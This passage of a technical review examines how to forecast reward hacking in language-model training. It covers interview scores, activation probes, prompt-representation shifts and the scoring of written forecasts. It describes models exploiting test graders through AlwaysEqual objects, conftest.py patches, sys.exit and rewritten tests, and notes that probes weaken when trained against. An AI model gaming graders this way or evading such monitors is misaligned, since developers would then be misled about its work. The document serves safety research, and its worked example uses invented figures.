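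At step 40, well after the correctness component had passed its threshold, the model's reasoning still described 82% of known exploits as correct and 11% as wrong. By step 200, it described 14% as correct and 74% as wrong. The early rise in the correctness component may therefore show mostly that the model had learned to discuss correctness. The order of the three components may also reflect the difficulty of the questions, since it is easier to give an opinion on a piece of code than to explain how it would fool a test program. Explaining the mechanism is the component most specific to hacking, and it appeared roughly 60 steps before onset.

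### The score as a forecast

To forecast onset, Beigi and colleagues combine the components into one score, the share of a fixed set of known exploits for which the model's answers reach 4 on all three questions. This score passed 0.35 at about step 124, some 40 steps before onset. The higher the score, the sooner onset followed. It came within about 20 steps of a score of 0.55, within about 40 steps of 0.35, and more than 60 steps after 0.15.

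The harder test is whether the score improves on predictions made from the current hack rate alone, because both rise during training. Beigi and colleagues sorted 200 pre-onset checkpoints by both measures and looked at the hack rate 20 steps later. The middle row's range follows from the other two.

| Hack rate now | 20 steps later, low score | 20 steps later, middle score | 20 steps later, high score |
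|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints that hacked in fewer than 5% of rollouts but had a high score reached 37%, while those that already hacked in 15% to 30% of rollouts but had a low score reached only 25%. Ranking by hack rate alone would have put these two groups in the wrong order.

The top row is weaker evidence than it looks, because it groups checkpoints with hack rates as different as 0.1% and 4.9%. Rising from just below 5% to 37% in 20 steps takes a gain of about 0.12 in log-odds per step. At that pace, a checkpoint at 4.9% reaches about 36%, but one at 0.1% reaches about 1%. If the high-scoring checkpoints were mostly near the top of the range, the score might only be a stand-in for the exact hack rate.

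The bottom row is harder to explain this way. Even if every low-scoring checkpoint had been at 15% and every high-scoring one at 30%, growth at a common pace would leave them 0.89 apart in log-odds. The observed results, 25% and 63%, are 1.63 apart, so the score seems to carry information about how fast hacking will grow. A regression that also includes the exact hack rate, its recent growth and the step number would show how much. The step number matters because high-scoring checkpoints probably come later in training, and in repeated runs of one recipe a late step also suggests that onset is near.

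It isn't clear how many independent runs the 200 checkpoints come from. There would be about 12 runs if checkpoints were saved every ten steps up to step 164, or about five if they were saved every four steps. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run are nearly the same model, so the 37% could come from only one or two runs. If all the checkpoints come from runs that later hacked, as "before onset" suggests, the table can help predict when a run will hack but not whether it will.

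The 40-step lead also has problems. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.35 threshold is specific to these curves, although they found the same order at nearby thresholds. The curves are also averages over runs, which can look more gradual than any single run. The top row implies a pace of 0.12, nearly three times the averaged curve's 0.043 between 25% and 40%, so a single run may leave less time than the average suggests.

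A lead of 40 steps is not obviously better than counting exploits, either. If the log-odds of the averaged hack rate had grown by 0.043 per step throughout, the rate would have been 5% about 43 steps before it reached 25%, and 1% about 81 steps before. A developer who runs a gold check on every rollout could have noticed either level. The questions help more when running the gold check at every step is impractical, because a developer needs it only once, to build the set of exploits.

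The questions may also miss exploits that the model stumbles on. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment, which estimated exploit rates from inserted openings, the model reached most early exploits by accident during ordinary reasoning. Training could make such an exploit more common before the model can explain why it works. The coding model tended to defend its early exploits as correct, which is consistent with this, but its ability to explain them still rose before it hacked frequently.

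### Other models

Beigi and colleagues repeated the training with other models and compared their final scores and hack rates. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached a score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%. The 7-billion version reached 0.62 and 48%, and the 14-billion version reached 0.78 and 65%. Base models (those without instruction tuning) of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families had scores between 0.60 and 0.65 and hack rates between 45% and 50%.

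Instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, weakened the match between score and hack rate. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score of all the models, 0.82, but the lowest hack rate of the instruction-tuned models, 48%, so a threshold calibrated on one model may not suit another. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety training partly suppressed its hacking. All of these comparisons were made at the end of training, so they show that the score and hacking are correlated but don't test whether the score can forecast hacking. The smallest model may have scored low simply because it was too weak to explain an exploit or write one.

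### When the reward changes

The score measures an ability, and whether the model uses it depends on what the grader rewards. When Beigi and colleagues switched the hacking model to the gold reward, hacking nearly disappeared, but the score fell only from 0.74 to about 0.73. The score also stayed high in a copy of the model that they trained on the proxy tests with all three loopholes closed.

A developer who repairs an environment mid-run should therefore expect the score to stay high, even though the exploit no longer earns reward. A high score would then be a false alarm as a forecast of onset, but it is still a reason to be careful with the checkpoint, since hacking returned within 22 steps when the flawed reward came back.

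Beigi and colleagues connect this fast return with the score's persistence, but part of the speed has a simpler explanation. The first run began with hardly any hacking, whereas the second climb started from a hack rate of 3%. At 0.043 per step, the original climb from 3% to 25% would have taken about 55 steps. The return took 22 steps, so it was faster by a factor of about 2.5, rather than the 7.5 obtained by comparing it with the full 164 steps.

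Over 70 steps of training on random rewards, the score fell to about 0.15, the level the researchers give for an honest model. They conclude that the ability persists under any consistent reward and fades under an inconsistent one. Random rewards might also have lowered the score by making the model worse at giving clear answers of any kind.

The most practical result comes from closing two loopholes and leaving the third open. Sixty steps later, the model used the remaining exploit in 61% of rollouts when it was AlwaysEqual, 54% when it was conftest.py and 49% when it was sys.exit. The model's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did. A developer who has just closed one loophole could ask the model about the others on the audit's list and check which explanations improve. However, the warning is short, and the model in this experiment was already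 hacking.

### Reading activations

Questioning a model depends on what it will write. A developer with access to the weights can instead read the model's activations, the long list of numbers that represents the text so far at each layer. A *probe* is a simple classifier on these numbers. Many probes are just a direction, which the developer finds by averaging the activations for examples with some property and subtracting the average for examples without it. The developer then scores new text by how far its activations lie along that direction.

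Beigi and colleagues built one direction per component from the activations just before the model answered their questions. On held-out examples, the AUC was 0.86 for judging correctness, 0.90 for predicting the tests and 0.85 for explaining the exploit. When the test examples came from a type of exploit left out of the fitting, the AUCs fell only to between 0.81 and 0.86. Removing all three directions from the model's activations cut the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without a grader barely changed (61% before, 59% after). Removing them also reduced honest solutions tailored to the visible tests and increased ordinary failures, so the directions seem to matter for anything the model does when a grader is involved.

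The activations gave little earlier warning than the answers. They passed their thresholds only 4 to 7 steps before the answers did, a gap that could easily come from the choice of thresholds. The directions also came from step 200, after onset, so they would not have been available at step 96 of that run.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, avoided this problem by using directions that a developer could compute before training. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday situations. The sentences in a pair differed only in whether the speaker takes a shortcut, such as closing support tickets without fixing the issue. The average difference in activations over 60 of the pairs gave a "shortcut" direction, which correctly classified all of the other 20. They made similar directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated.

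Wu and Tang then trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on LeetCode problems with the run_tests() loophole open. A direction computed from the starting policy was almost identical to one computed after training (cosine similarity of at least 0.99). The shortcut score separated hacking rollouts from others with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for control directions such as formality. The deception direction was much weaker, and awareness of evaluation rose moderately in one model and stayed about the same in the other.

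However, the shortcut score rose together with the hack rate, and Wu and Tang do not report that it rose first. This would be expected if the score detects the exploit in code the model has already written. They describe taking the reading at the end of the prompt, but the prompt is identical for all rollouts of a task. A reading there could not distinguish one rollout from another, so the scores presumably include activations from the answer.

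Their runs also show why a warning signal shouldn't depend on steady growth. In all five seeds for each model, the model tried to rewrite the tests in the first ten steps, failed because its own solutions could not pass the rewritten tests, and went back to honest attempts until about step 25. It then started writing tests that only print values, and hacking became dominant. A developer who saw the early attempts decline might have concluded that the model would not learn to hack. When easier problems gave Phi-4-mini enough honest reward, this return to hacking never happened.

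Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, provide some evidence that a probe can generalise to models it was not fitted to. They fine-tuned three model families on mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples. They fitted the probe only to models trained on 0% or 100% hacking examples, then applied it to models trained on 5%, 10%, 50% and 90%. The probe's average output generally rose with the share of hacking examples in the training data.

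A developer could copy this design by using a clean run and a fully hacked run as reference points and placing the checkpoints of a new run between them. Because the probe learned to tell two fine-tuned models apart, it may respond to a change in the whole model and not just to individual hacks, which would be useful for forecasting. But these models learned from written examples rather than rewards, and the researchers tested whether the probe detects hacking in an answer, not whether it predicts hacking later in training.

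Moving a probe to another kind of task creates a calibration problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applied directions from agentic coding, where a model works through many actions, to questions in ordinary language. Steering the model with these directions still reduced hacking, but the activations were distributed differently on the new questions, and the researchers used 91 of the 400 new examples to choose new thresholds. A developer with an unfamiliar environment has no hacking examples for this, so only the trend in the probe's scores over the run would mean much.

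The signal can also weaken if the developer trains against it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalised models for activations that a probe associated with an unwanted concept. When the training update could lower the probe's score by changing the activations directly, the original probe became much less reliable, even where hacking had stopped. The probe stayed largely reliable when its score only affected which outputs earned reward. A new linear probe, fitted after training, recovered the concept in most settings. A developer using a probe as both a penalty and a warning should therefore use its score only to set the reward and refit the probe at intervals, which requires fresh labels.

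### When a simple check does as well

One small experiment suggests that probes often do worse than simpler tools. A researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic with a grader that also accepted one particular wrong answer. The model never found the loophole by itself. After the researcher put the wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, added an example that copied it and made the sums harder, the hacking rate rose from 0% to 100% in about five steps.

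A probe on the model's activations identified the hacks with an AUC of 0.998, but a program that compared the answer with the hint was right every time, and even a classifier that looked only at the size of the answer reached 0.98. The researcher then changed the grader to require some written working, hoping to produce a disguised hack that only a probe could catch. Instead, the model learned to do the sums honestly, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

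This result comes from a single seed of a very small model, but wherever a program can check the answer in every rollout, a probe that labels rollouts adds almost nothing. The result is weaker evidence about forecasting. The combined score of Beigi and colleagues is useful only if the model can explain an exploit before the exploit is common, when there are few bad rollouts for a program to find. The arithmetic run also changed too abruptly for any signal to give advance warning.

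Probes and questions ought to be most useful where no program can check the answer, such as advice or open-ended writing, but that is also where there is the least evidence. Beigi and colleagues studied only coding tasks graded by running tests, and only exploits they already knew about.

### Changes in how the model represents the prompt

The model's activations on the prompt, before it has written anything, are another possible signal. In the arithmetic experiment, a probe at the end of the prompt could barely tell which rollouts would be hacks, with an AUC of 0.565. Rollouts from the same prompt share the same activations up to that point, so a probe there cannot separate a hack from an honest answer to the same question. These activations would still be enough for a forecaster if they shifted as hacking became more likely overall.

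Some evidence suggests that they do. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes training with an added penalty, called prompt KL regularisation, on three tasks with loopholes. As a language model reads the prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The penalty measures how far these probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and it does not constrain the answer. Hack rates stayed under 3%, compared with up to 100% in ordinary training, and accuracy on the real task stayed the same or improved.

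In two further experiments, changing the model's activations on the prompt gave a better trade-off between hacking and accuracy than changing them on the answer. Swapping prompt activations between models could also transfer or reduce hacking. Together, these results suggest that a hacking model has partly changed how it represents the task.

A developer could log the same quantity without penalising it. This would require running the starting policy on the same prompts, but no grader, list of exploits or extra rollouts. The penalty experiments establish that the prompt representation matters for hacking, but to be useful for forecasting, it would also have to change before the hack rate does. Training with a sound grader also changes activations. In the arithmetic experiment, it shifted the final layer's activations by about 25% on correct answers. A developer would therefore need to compare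 the signal with that from a run in which the loophole is closed.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes a measure closer to questioning. The method changes what a model believes the grader prefers, then measures how far the model's behaviour moves towards that preference. Models trained to hack moved further than the original models did. The researchers suggest that this gap could serve as an early warning, but say it still needs validation during training runs.

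### What a prospective test would need

None of these signals has yet been shown to predict a run's outcome before it was known. To test the questioning score this way, a forecaster would fix the exploits, questions, judges and threshold before the run begins. The exploits could come from an audit of the environment, and the threshold and any activation directions from reference runs. At each checkpoint, the forecaster would record a prediction before the next rollouts are generated. This needn't take much compute, since 200 exploits with three questions each require 600 short answers per checkpoint, or a little over two steps' worth of rollouts, plus the judging.

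The SimHack test by Deng and colleagues, with ten seeds for each of eight recipes, is a good guide to how many runs to use, since a lead measured on averaged curves hides the variation between seeds. The test set should include runs that never hack, some of them with the loophole closed, because Beigi and colleagues found high scores where hacking was no longer rewarded. Ten runs that never hack and raise no false alarm would still be consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 26%.

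The score would also have to beat forecasts that use only the same run's exact hack rate, its growth, the number of attempted hacks and the step. Finally, the environment should contain at least one exploit that the forecaster's questions leave out, because asking a model to explain AlwaysEqual may not warn of an exploit that nobody has listed. The only evidence so far that it might is the directions' success on left-out exploit types.

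## Turning signals into a forecast and scoring it

A forecaster has to write the forecast down before the run, precisely enough that someone else could tell from the finished run whether it came true. That means naming the type of exploit, the detector that will count it, the threshold for onset and the horizon (the last step the forecast covers). The forecaster then gives a probability that onset happens by the horizon and a range of steps in which to expect it.

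### Forecasts on record

Lyu and colleagues recorded forecasts of this kind for ten runs. For each type of exploit, they multiplied three numbers: the rollouts per step (256), the share of the starting policy's rollouts that contained the exploit, and the share of those that the judge accepted. They call the product *exposure*. It is the number of rewarded exploits that a step should contain at the start of the run. They predicted that the exploit with the highest exposure would take off first, and they took the step from a line fitted to their earlier runs:

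ln t = 5.64 − 1.03 ln x,

where x is the exposure and t the step of onset. Doubling the exposure roughly halves the time to onset. The scatter of the earlier runs around the line gave a 90% window, from about half the predicted step to nearly twice that step. For one run with an exposure of 3.33, they predicted onset at step 82, with a window from 44 to 153. It came at step 60.

The forecasts were right about the exploit in nine of the ten runs, and in all nine the onset fell inside the window. Nine runs are too few to show that the windows catch 90% of onsets. Windows that do would catch all nine 39% of the time, and windows that catch only 72% would still do so about one time in 20.

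In the six runs that started with only two planted exploits, onset always came earlier than predicted, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step. If the predicted steps had been true medians, all six onsets would come early about one time in 64. The line came from runs with 14 planted exploits, and it probably predicts onset too late for runs with fewer.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer plans a run of 400 steps, with 16 rollouts on each of 16 tasks per step. The exploit is any change to the code that runs the tests. The detector is a script that reruns each submission against hidden tests in a clean copy of the environment. Onset is the first step at which half of the rollouts are exploits.

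The developer has already trained a smaller model eight times in this environment. Six runs reached onset, at steps 90, 130, 160, 210, 260 and 340, and two ended without it. Adding one imaginary run with onset and one without gives an estimated onset probability of 7 out of 10, or odds of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. The imaginary runs keep the estimate below certainty even when all eight real runs reach onset.

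Each of the other findings multiplies these odds by a factor equal to its frequency among runs that hack divided by its frequency among runs that don't. The factors should cover only differences between the planned run and the reference runs, because any loophole or hard task that both share has already affected how often the reference runs hacked.

- **Starting rate:** The larger model produces 6 exploits in 20,000 samples, or 0.03%, with a 95% interval from 0.011% to 0.065%. The smaller model's rate was 0.04%, so the factor is 0.8.
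- **Audit:** A stronger model, told to cheat, breaks 12% of the tasks, some of them by a route that the smaller model never used. The factor is 1.3.
- **Solvability:** The larger model never solves 40% of the tasks, compared with 55% for the smaller one. Exploits will face more competition from correct answers, so the factor is 0.7.

The product is 2.33 × 0.8 × 1.3 × 0.7 = 1.70, which is a probability of 63%. For the range, the developer can use the six known onsets. A new draw from the same distribution falls between the lowest and the highest of six earlier draws with a probability of 5/7, or 71%. The written forecast is then:

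> If the run follows the recorded recipe, there is a 63% chance that the script counts this type of exploit in at least half of the rollouts at some step up to step 400. If that happens, there is a 71% chance that it first happens between steps 90 and 340.

After 20 steps, the run has produced 5,120 rollouts. At an unchanged rate of 0.03%, they should contain about 1.5 exploits. Suppose that the reference runs that later hacked had produced about twice as many exploits by this point as their starting rate implied, and that the other two had produced about as many as it implied. Let λ be the expected number at the unchanged rate and k the number that the developer counts. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, the factor is

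2^k × e^(−λ).

Four exploits in the first 20 steps multiply the odds by 16 × 0.215, or 3.4, which raises the odds to 5.85 and the probability of onset to 85%. Half of the known onsets came by step 200, so the chance of onset by that step rises from 31% to 43%. With no exploits in the first 20 steps, the factor would have been 0.215 and the probability of onset 27%.

The table changes one finding at a time and recalculates the forecast of 85%. The new factors are invented too.

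| Input | Finding in the example | Changed finding | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits in the first 20 steps | 4 | None | 27% |
| Reference runs | 6 of 8 hacked | 2 of 8 hacked | 52% |
| Starting rate | 0.03% | 0.065% (factor 1.3) | 61% |
| Audit | 12% of tasks broken | None broken (factor 0.7) | 76% |
| Tasks the model never solves | 40% | 60% (factor 1.3) | 92% |

The early count affects the forecast most, followed by the reference runs. The starting rate matters mainly because it determines how to interpret the early count. If the rate were 0.065%, the top of its interval, we would expect 3.3 exploits in the first 20 steps even without growth, and seeing four would be weak evidence that the run will stay clean. Taking more samples would reduce this uncertainty fairly easily. If 100,000 samples contained 30 exploits, the interval would shrink to between 0.020% and 0.043%. Collecting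 that many samples would take about as many rollouts as the run uses.

The Poisson factor also assumes that the four exploits are separate events. If they all came from one task's group of 16 rollouts, they may show only that this task is easy to exploit. Counting them as a single event gives a factor of 0.43 and a probability of 42%, half the original figure. The developer should check where the exploits occurred before updating the forecast.

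### The Brier score

The *Brier score* measures how far the forecast probabilities were from what happened. It is the average, over all runs, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the run hacked, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and zero is perfect.

Suppose that 14 of 20 runs hack. A forecaster who says 70% every time scores 0.3² = 0.09 on each run that hacks and 0.7² = 0.49 on each that doesn't, for an average of (14 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49)/20 = 0.21. Even a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25. A predictor has to score below 0.21 to show that it can tell these runs apart.

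The constant 70% forecast has an unfair advantage, since nobody knew beforehand that 14 of the 20 runs would hack. A fairer baseline is the share of earlier runs that hacked. Both forecasts should also cover the same runs, because scores vary a lot between small sets. If each run really has a 70% chance of hacking, the constant forecast's score on 20 runs has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the difference between a score of 0.15 on one set and 0.21 on another could be luck.

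### AUC with few runs

AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. With 6 positive and 10 negative cases there are 60 positive-negative pairs, so each misordered pair lowers the AUC by 1/60, or about 0.017. The 0.90 that EleutherAI reports for its earliest data corresponds to six misordered pairs. One positive case ranked below every negative case misorders ten pairs, which lowers the AUC by about 0.17.

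A predictor can also have a perfect AUC and badly calibrated probabilities. If it gives 4% to each of the six runs that hack and 2% to each of the ten that don't, its AUC is 1.00. Its Brier score is 0.35, much worse than the 0.23 from predicting 37.5% for every run.

The AUC also depends on whether the unit is a whole run or a pair of a run and an exploit type. Lyu and colleagues calculated most of their AUCs over pairs, with 14 exploit types per run. Exposure had an AUC of 0.974 on their four main judges and 0.995 on three held-out ones. Most of the 14 types never come close to spreading, so they are easy negatives. A developer usually cares about whether a run will hack at all, and on that question the highest exposure in each run had an AUC of 0.865 over the same 33 runs. Because results within a run are correlated, the researchers resampled whole runs to calculate intervals. The 33 runs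 also share three starting policies, so they repeated the main comparison with each starting policy counted once.

### The limit set by seed variation

Suppose that a recipe leads to hacking in a share q of its seeds, and that a forecaster who knows only the recipe gives a probability p. The expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero if the forecaster has the right probability. The second term is the same whatever the forecast. If 70% of seeds hack, the second term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and a forecaster who says 90% should expect a total score of 0.25. A lucky set of runs can bring the score below 0.21, but no forecast made from the recipe alone can have an expected score below that.

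If the 20 runs above all followed one recipe, the 0.21 from always saying 70% was probably close to the best score anyone could get before training. If they were split between two recipes, with hacking in all ten runs of one and four of the ten runs of the other, a forecaster who knew both rates would score 0.12. Beating a forecast of the overall average may therefore show only that the predictor can tell recipes apart.

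Few groups have published how many seeds of one setup led to hacking. The clearest figures come from Wong and colleagues, who ran ten seeds of each setup in their coding environment. The intervals and limits here are calculated from their counts.

| Setup | Runs that hacked | 95% interval for the true share | Limit at the observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard problems | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% | 0 |
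| Easier problems | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 0.24 |
| Standard problems, exploits discarded before each update | 4 of 10 | 12% to 74% | 0.24 |

Ten seeds give only a rough estimate of the limit. Even in the setup where every run hacked, the true share of runs that hack could be 69%, which would make the limit 0.21. But the seed also set the task order in these runs, so the limit could be lower for a recipe with a fixed order.

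Chance also limits forecasts of timing, which is why Deng and colleagues found in their tests that five real runs of a recipe gave such an imprecise forecast of five others.

Only signals from the run itself can bring the expected score below the limit, because they reflect what this seed has sampled so far. The gain may be modest. In the worked example, if the 63% and the Poisson assumption are both right, the best expected score before training is 0.23. Counting exploits for 20 steps lowers it only to 0.19, because the counts overlap heavily between runs that hack and runs that don't.

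### Scoring runs that end before onset

A run that ends at step 200 without onset can't show whether a forecast for step 400 was right. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) gives a rule for data in which the planned end of every observation is known. At each step t, the forecaster scores only the runs whose planned length is at least t, comparing the forecast probability of onset by step t with whether onset had happened by then. Repeating this at several steps, such as 100, 200, 300 and 400, scores the forecast distribution of onset times.

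The rule also drops short runs that hacked, because keeping them while dropping the clean short runs would inflate the hack rate. Suppose ten runs have a planned length of 200 steps and five of them hack. Ten others run for 400 steps, and seven of those hack. At step 400, only the second group counts, and its hack rate is 70%. If the forecaster drops the five clean short runs but keeps the five that hacked, the rate becomes 12 out of 15, or 80%, and forecasts that are too high look better than they are.

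Kvamme and Borgan found this problem in data on customers leaving a music-streaming service. One model dropped each customer once their record ended, which made it overestimate how many would leave. At long horizons, it still did better than a sounder model on the usual censoring-adjusted Brier score.

The rule works only if the end of the run was fixed in advance. If a developer stops a run because its hack rate is climbing, the end depends on the outcome, and excluding the run from scoring removes the kind of run the forecaster was trying to predict. The developer can let a copy of the run continue for scoring. Without a copy, it is safer to report such runs separately and give two scores, one counting all of them as hacking and one counting none.

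A run with several possible exploits raises a similar problem, since the first to spread can crowd out the rest. Once one type of exploit took off in a run, Lyu and colleagues stopped tracking the others. They then estimated how quickly each type takes off in runs where none has yet. Each one-unit increase in log exposure (about a 2.7-fold increase in exposure) multiplied this rate by 10.5, with an interval from 5.1 to 58.8.

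### How forecasts mislead

Researchers need runs that hack, so they choose environments where hacking happens. Wong and colleagues built theirs so that hacking would emerge without special prompts or fine-tuning. Warning signs therefore look more reliable in these environments than they would in ordinary training. Suppose a sign appears in 90% of runs that hack and 20% of runs that don't. If 70% of runs in the test environment hack, 91% of warnings are correct, but if 5% of runs hack in ordinary training, only 19% are.

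Selection bias can also arise when researchers use the forecast to choose which runs to test. Before each of their six runs with two planted exploits, Lyu and colleagues required a highest exposure of at least 2.5, because their earlier runs had suggested that exploits take off only above 1.92. All six runs hacked, as predicted, but since none was predicted to stay clean, they couldn't test that kind of prediction.

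The cut-off of 1.92 was tuned on the runs it explains. It is the lowest exposure at which any exploit took off in the runs with the four main judges, so by construction no exploit in those runs took off below it. The fair test is on the three held-out judges, where the cut-off was right for eight of nine runs. If each prediction counts as 0% or 100%, its Brier score is 0.11, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting the observed rate of five in nine. That is a good result, but the test is small. The cut-off also applies only to hard problems, since exploits with exposures of up to 9.4 stayed rare on easy ones.

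Trying many signals on a few runs has the same effect as tuning. With 6 runs that hack and 10 that don't, the best of 20 useless, independent signals would typically reach an AUC of nearly 0.8. The forecaster should choose the signal on some recipes and score it on others. Splitting the seeds of one recipe isn't enough, because those runs share a starting policy and tasks.

A forecast for one type of exploit leaves out the types that nobody has thought of, and the detector also misses them when it records the outcome. If a forecaster gives a run a 10% chance of hacking and it hacks in an unknown way, the detector will record no hack, and the Brier score will be 0.01 when it should be 0.81. Lyu and colleagues count only 14 known types, and EleutherAI warns that a model can find exploits that nobody is monitoring. One remedy is to forecast separately whether the run will find any other exploit.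 The developer can settle that forecast by running the gold check on a random sample of rewarded rollouts and reading those that fail. Without a gold check, people have to read the whole sample.

A useful forecast can change the outcome it predicts, as when Deng and colleagues used theirs to choose task orders. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of hacking, the developer repairs the environment, and the run stays clean. The forecast scores 0.81, even though it may have been right about the original run. The written forecast therefore begins with "if the run follows the recorded recipe". If the developer changes the recipe, the forecaster should replace the old forecast with a new one and score only the new one. Lyu and colleagues did this when they blocked one exploit by rule and recorded new predictions for the altered runs. A developer who changes every high-risk run will have no way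 to check the high forecasts, so it is worth letting a few go ahead unchanged, at small scale and with no plan to release the model.

### Lead time and the threshold for acting

The time left to act is the lead time minus both the delay before someone sees the signal and the time needed to respond. Lyu and colleagues tested their models every ten steps and required a rise in two consecutive tests, so a signal could be up to 20 steps old before it was confirmed. Beigi and colleagues forecast the hack rate 20 steps ahead. A 20-step delay would use up that whole warning, while a 40-step lead would leave 20 steps to respond.

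The remaining 20 steps would take about 20 minutes at the average speed of Lyu and colleagues' runs, which was 300 steps in 4.8 hours. They would take a little over an hour at the speed of Deng and colleagues' Qwen3-4B runs, which took nearly four minutes per step on four processors. In either case, a warning in the middle of the night would need to pause the run automatically.

The interval between checkpoints matters too. If the program saves one every 50 steps and the warning comes 40 steps before onset, the latest checkpoint is between 40 and 90 steps before onset. The developer should also keep at least one older checkpoint, in case the model had already begun to learn the hack by the latest one.

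Whether to act on a given probability depends on two costs. Let F be the cost of acting on a run that would have stayed clean, and M the amount that acting would save on a run that would have hacked. If the probability of hacking is p, acting wastes (1 − p)F on average and doing nothing loses pM. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

If pausing to read rollouts takes the equivalent of 5 GPU-hours, and catching an exploit in time saves a 49 GPU-hour Qwen3-4B run, the threshold for pausing is 5/54, or about 9%. The developer in the worked example should pause at 85%, and would still have reason to at 27%. The threshold for abandoning the run is 50% if doing so wastes 49 GPU-hours after a false alarm and saves 49 otherwise. If a warning comes too late to prevent anything, M is near zero and no probability justifies acting on it.

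The loss from a miss may also be much larger than one run, for example if the model is later released. With M at 1,000 GPU-hours, the threshold for pausing falls to 0.5%. Checking whether forecasts that low come true as often as they should would take hundreds of runs, so a developer in this position would do better to read a sample of rollouts in every run, whatever the forecast.
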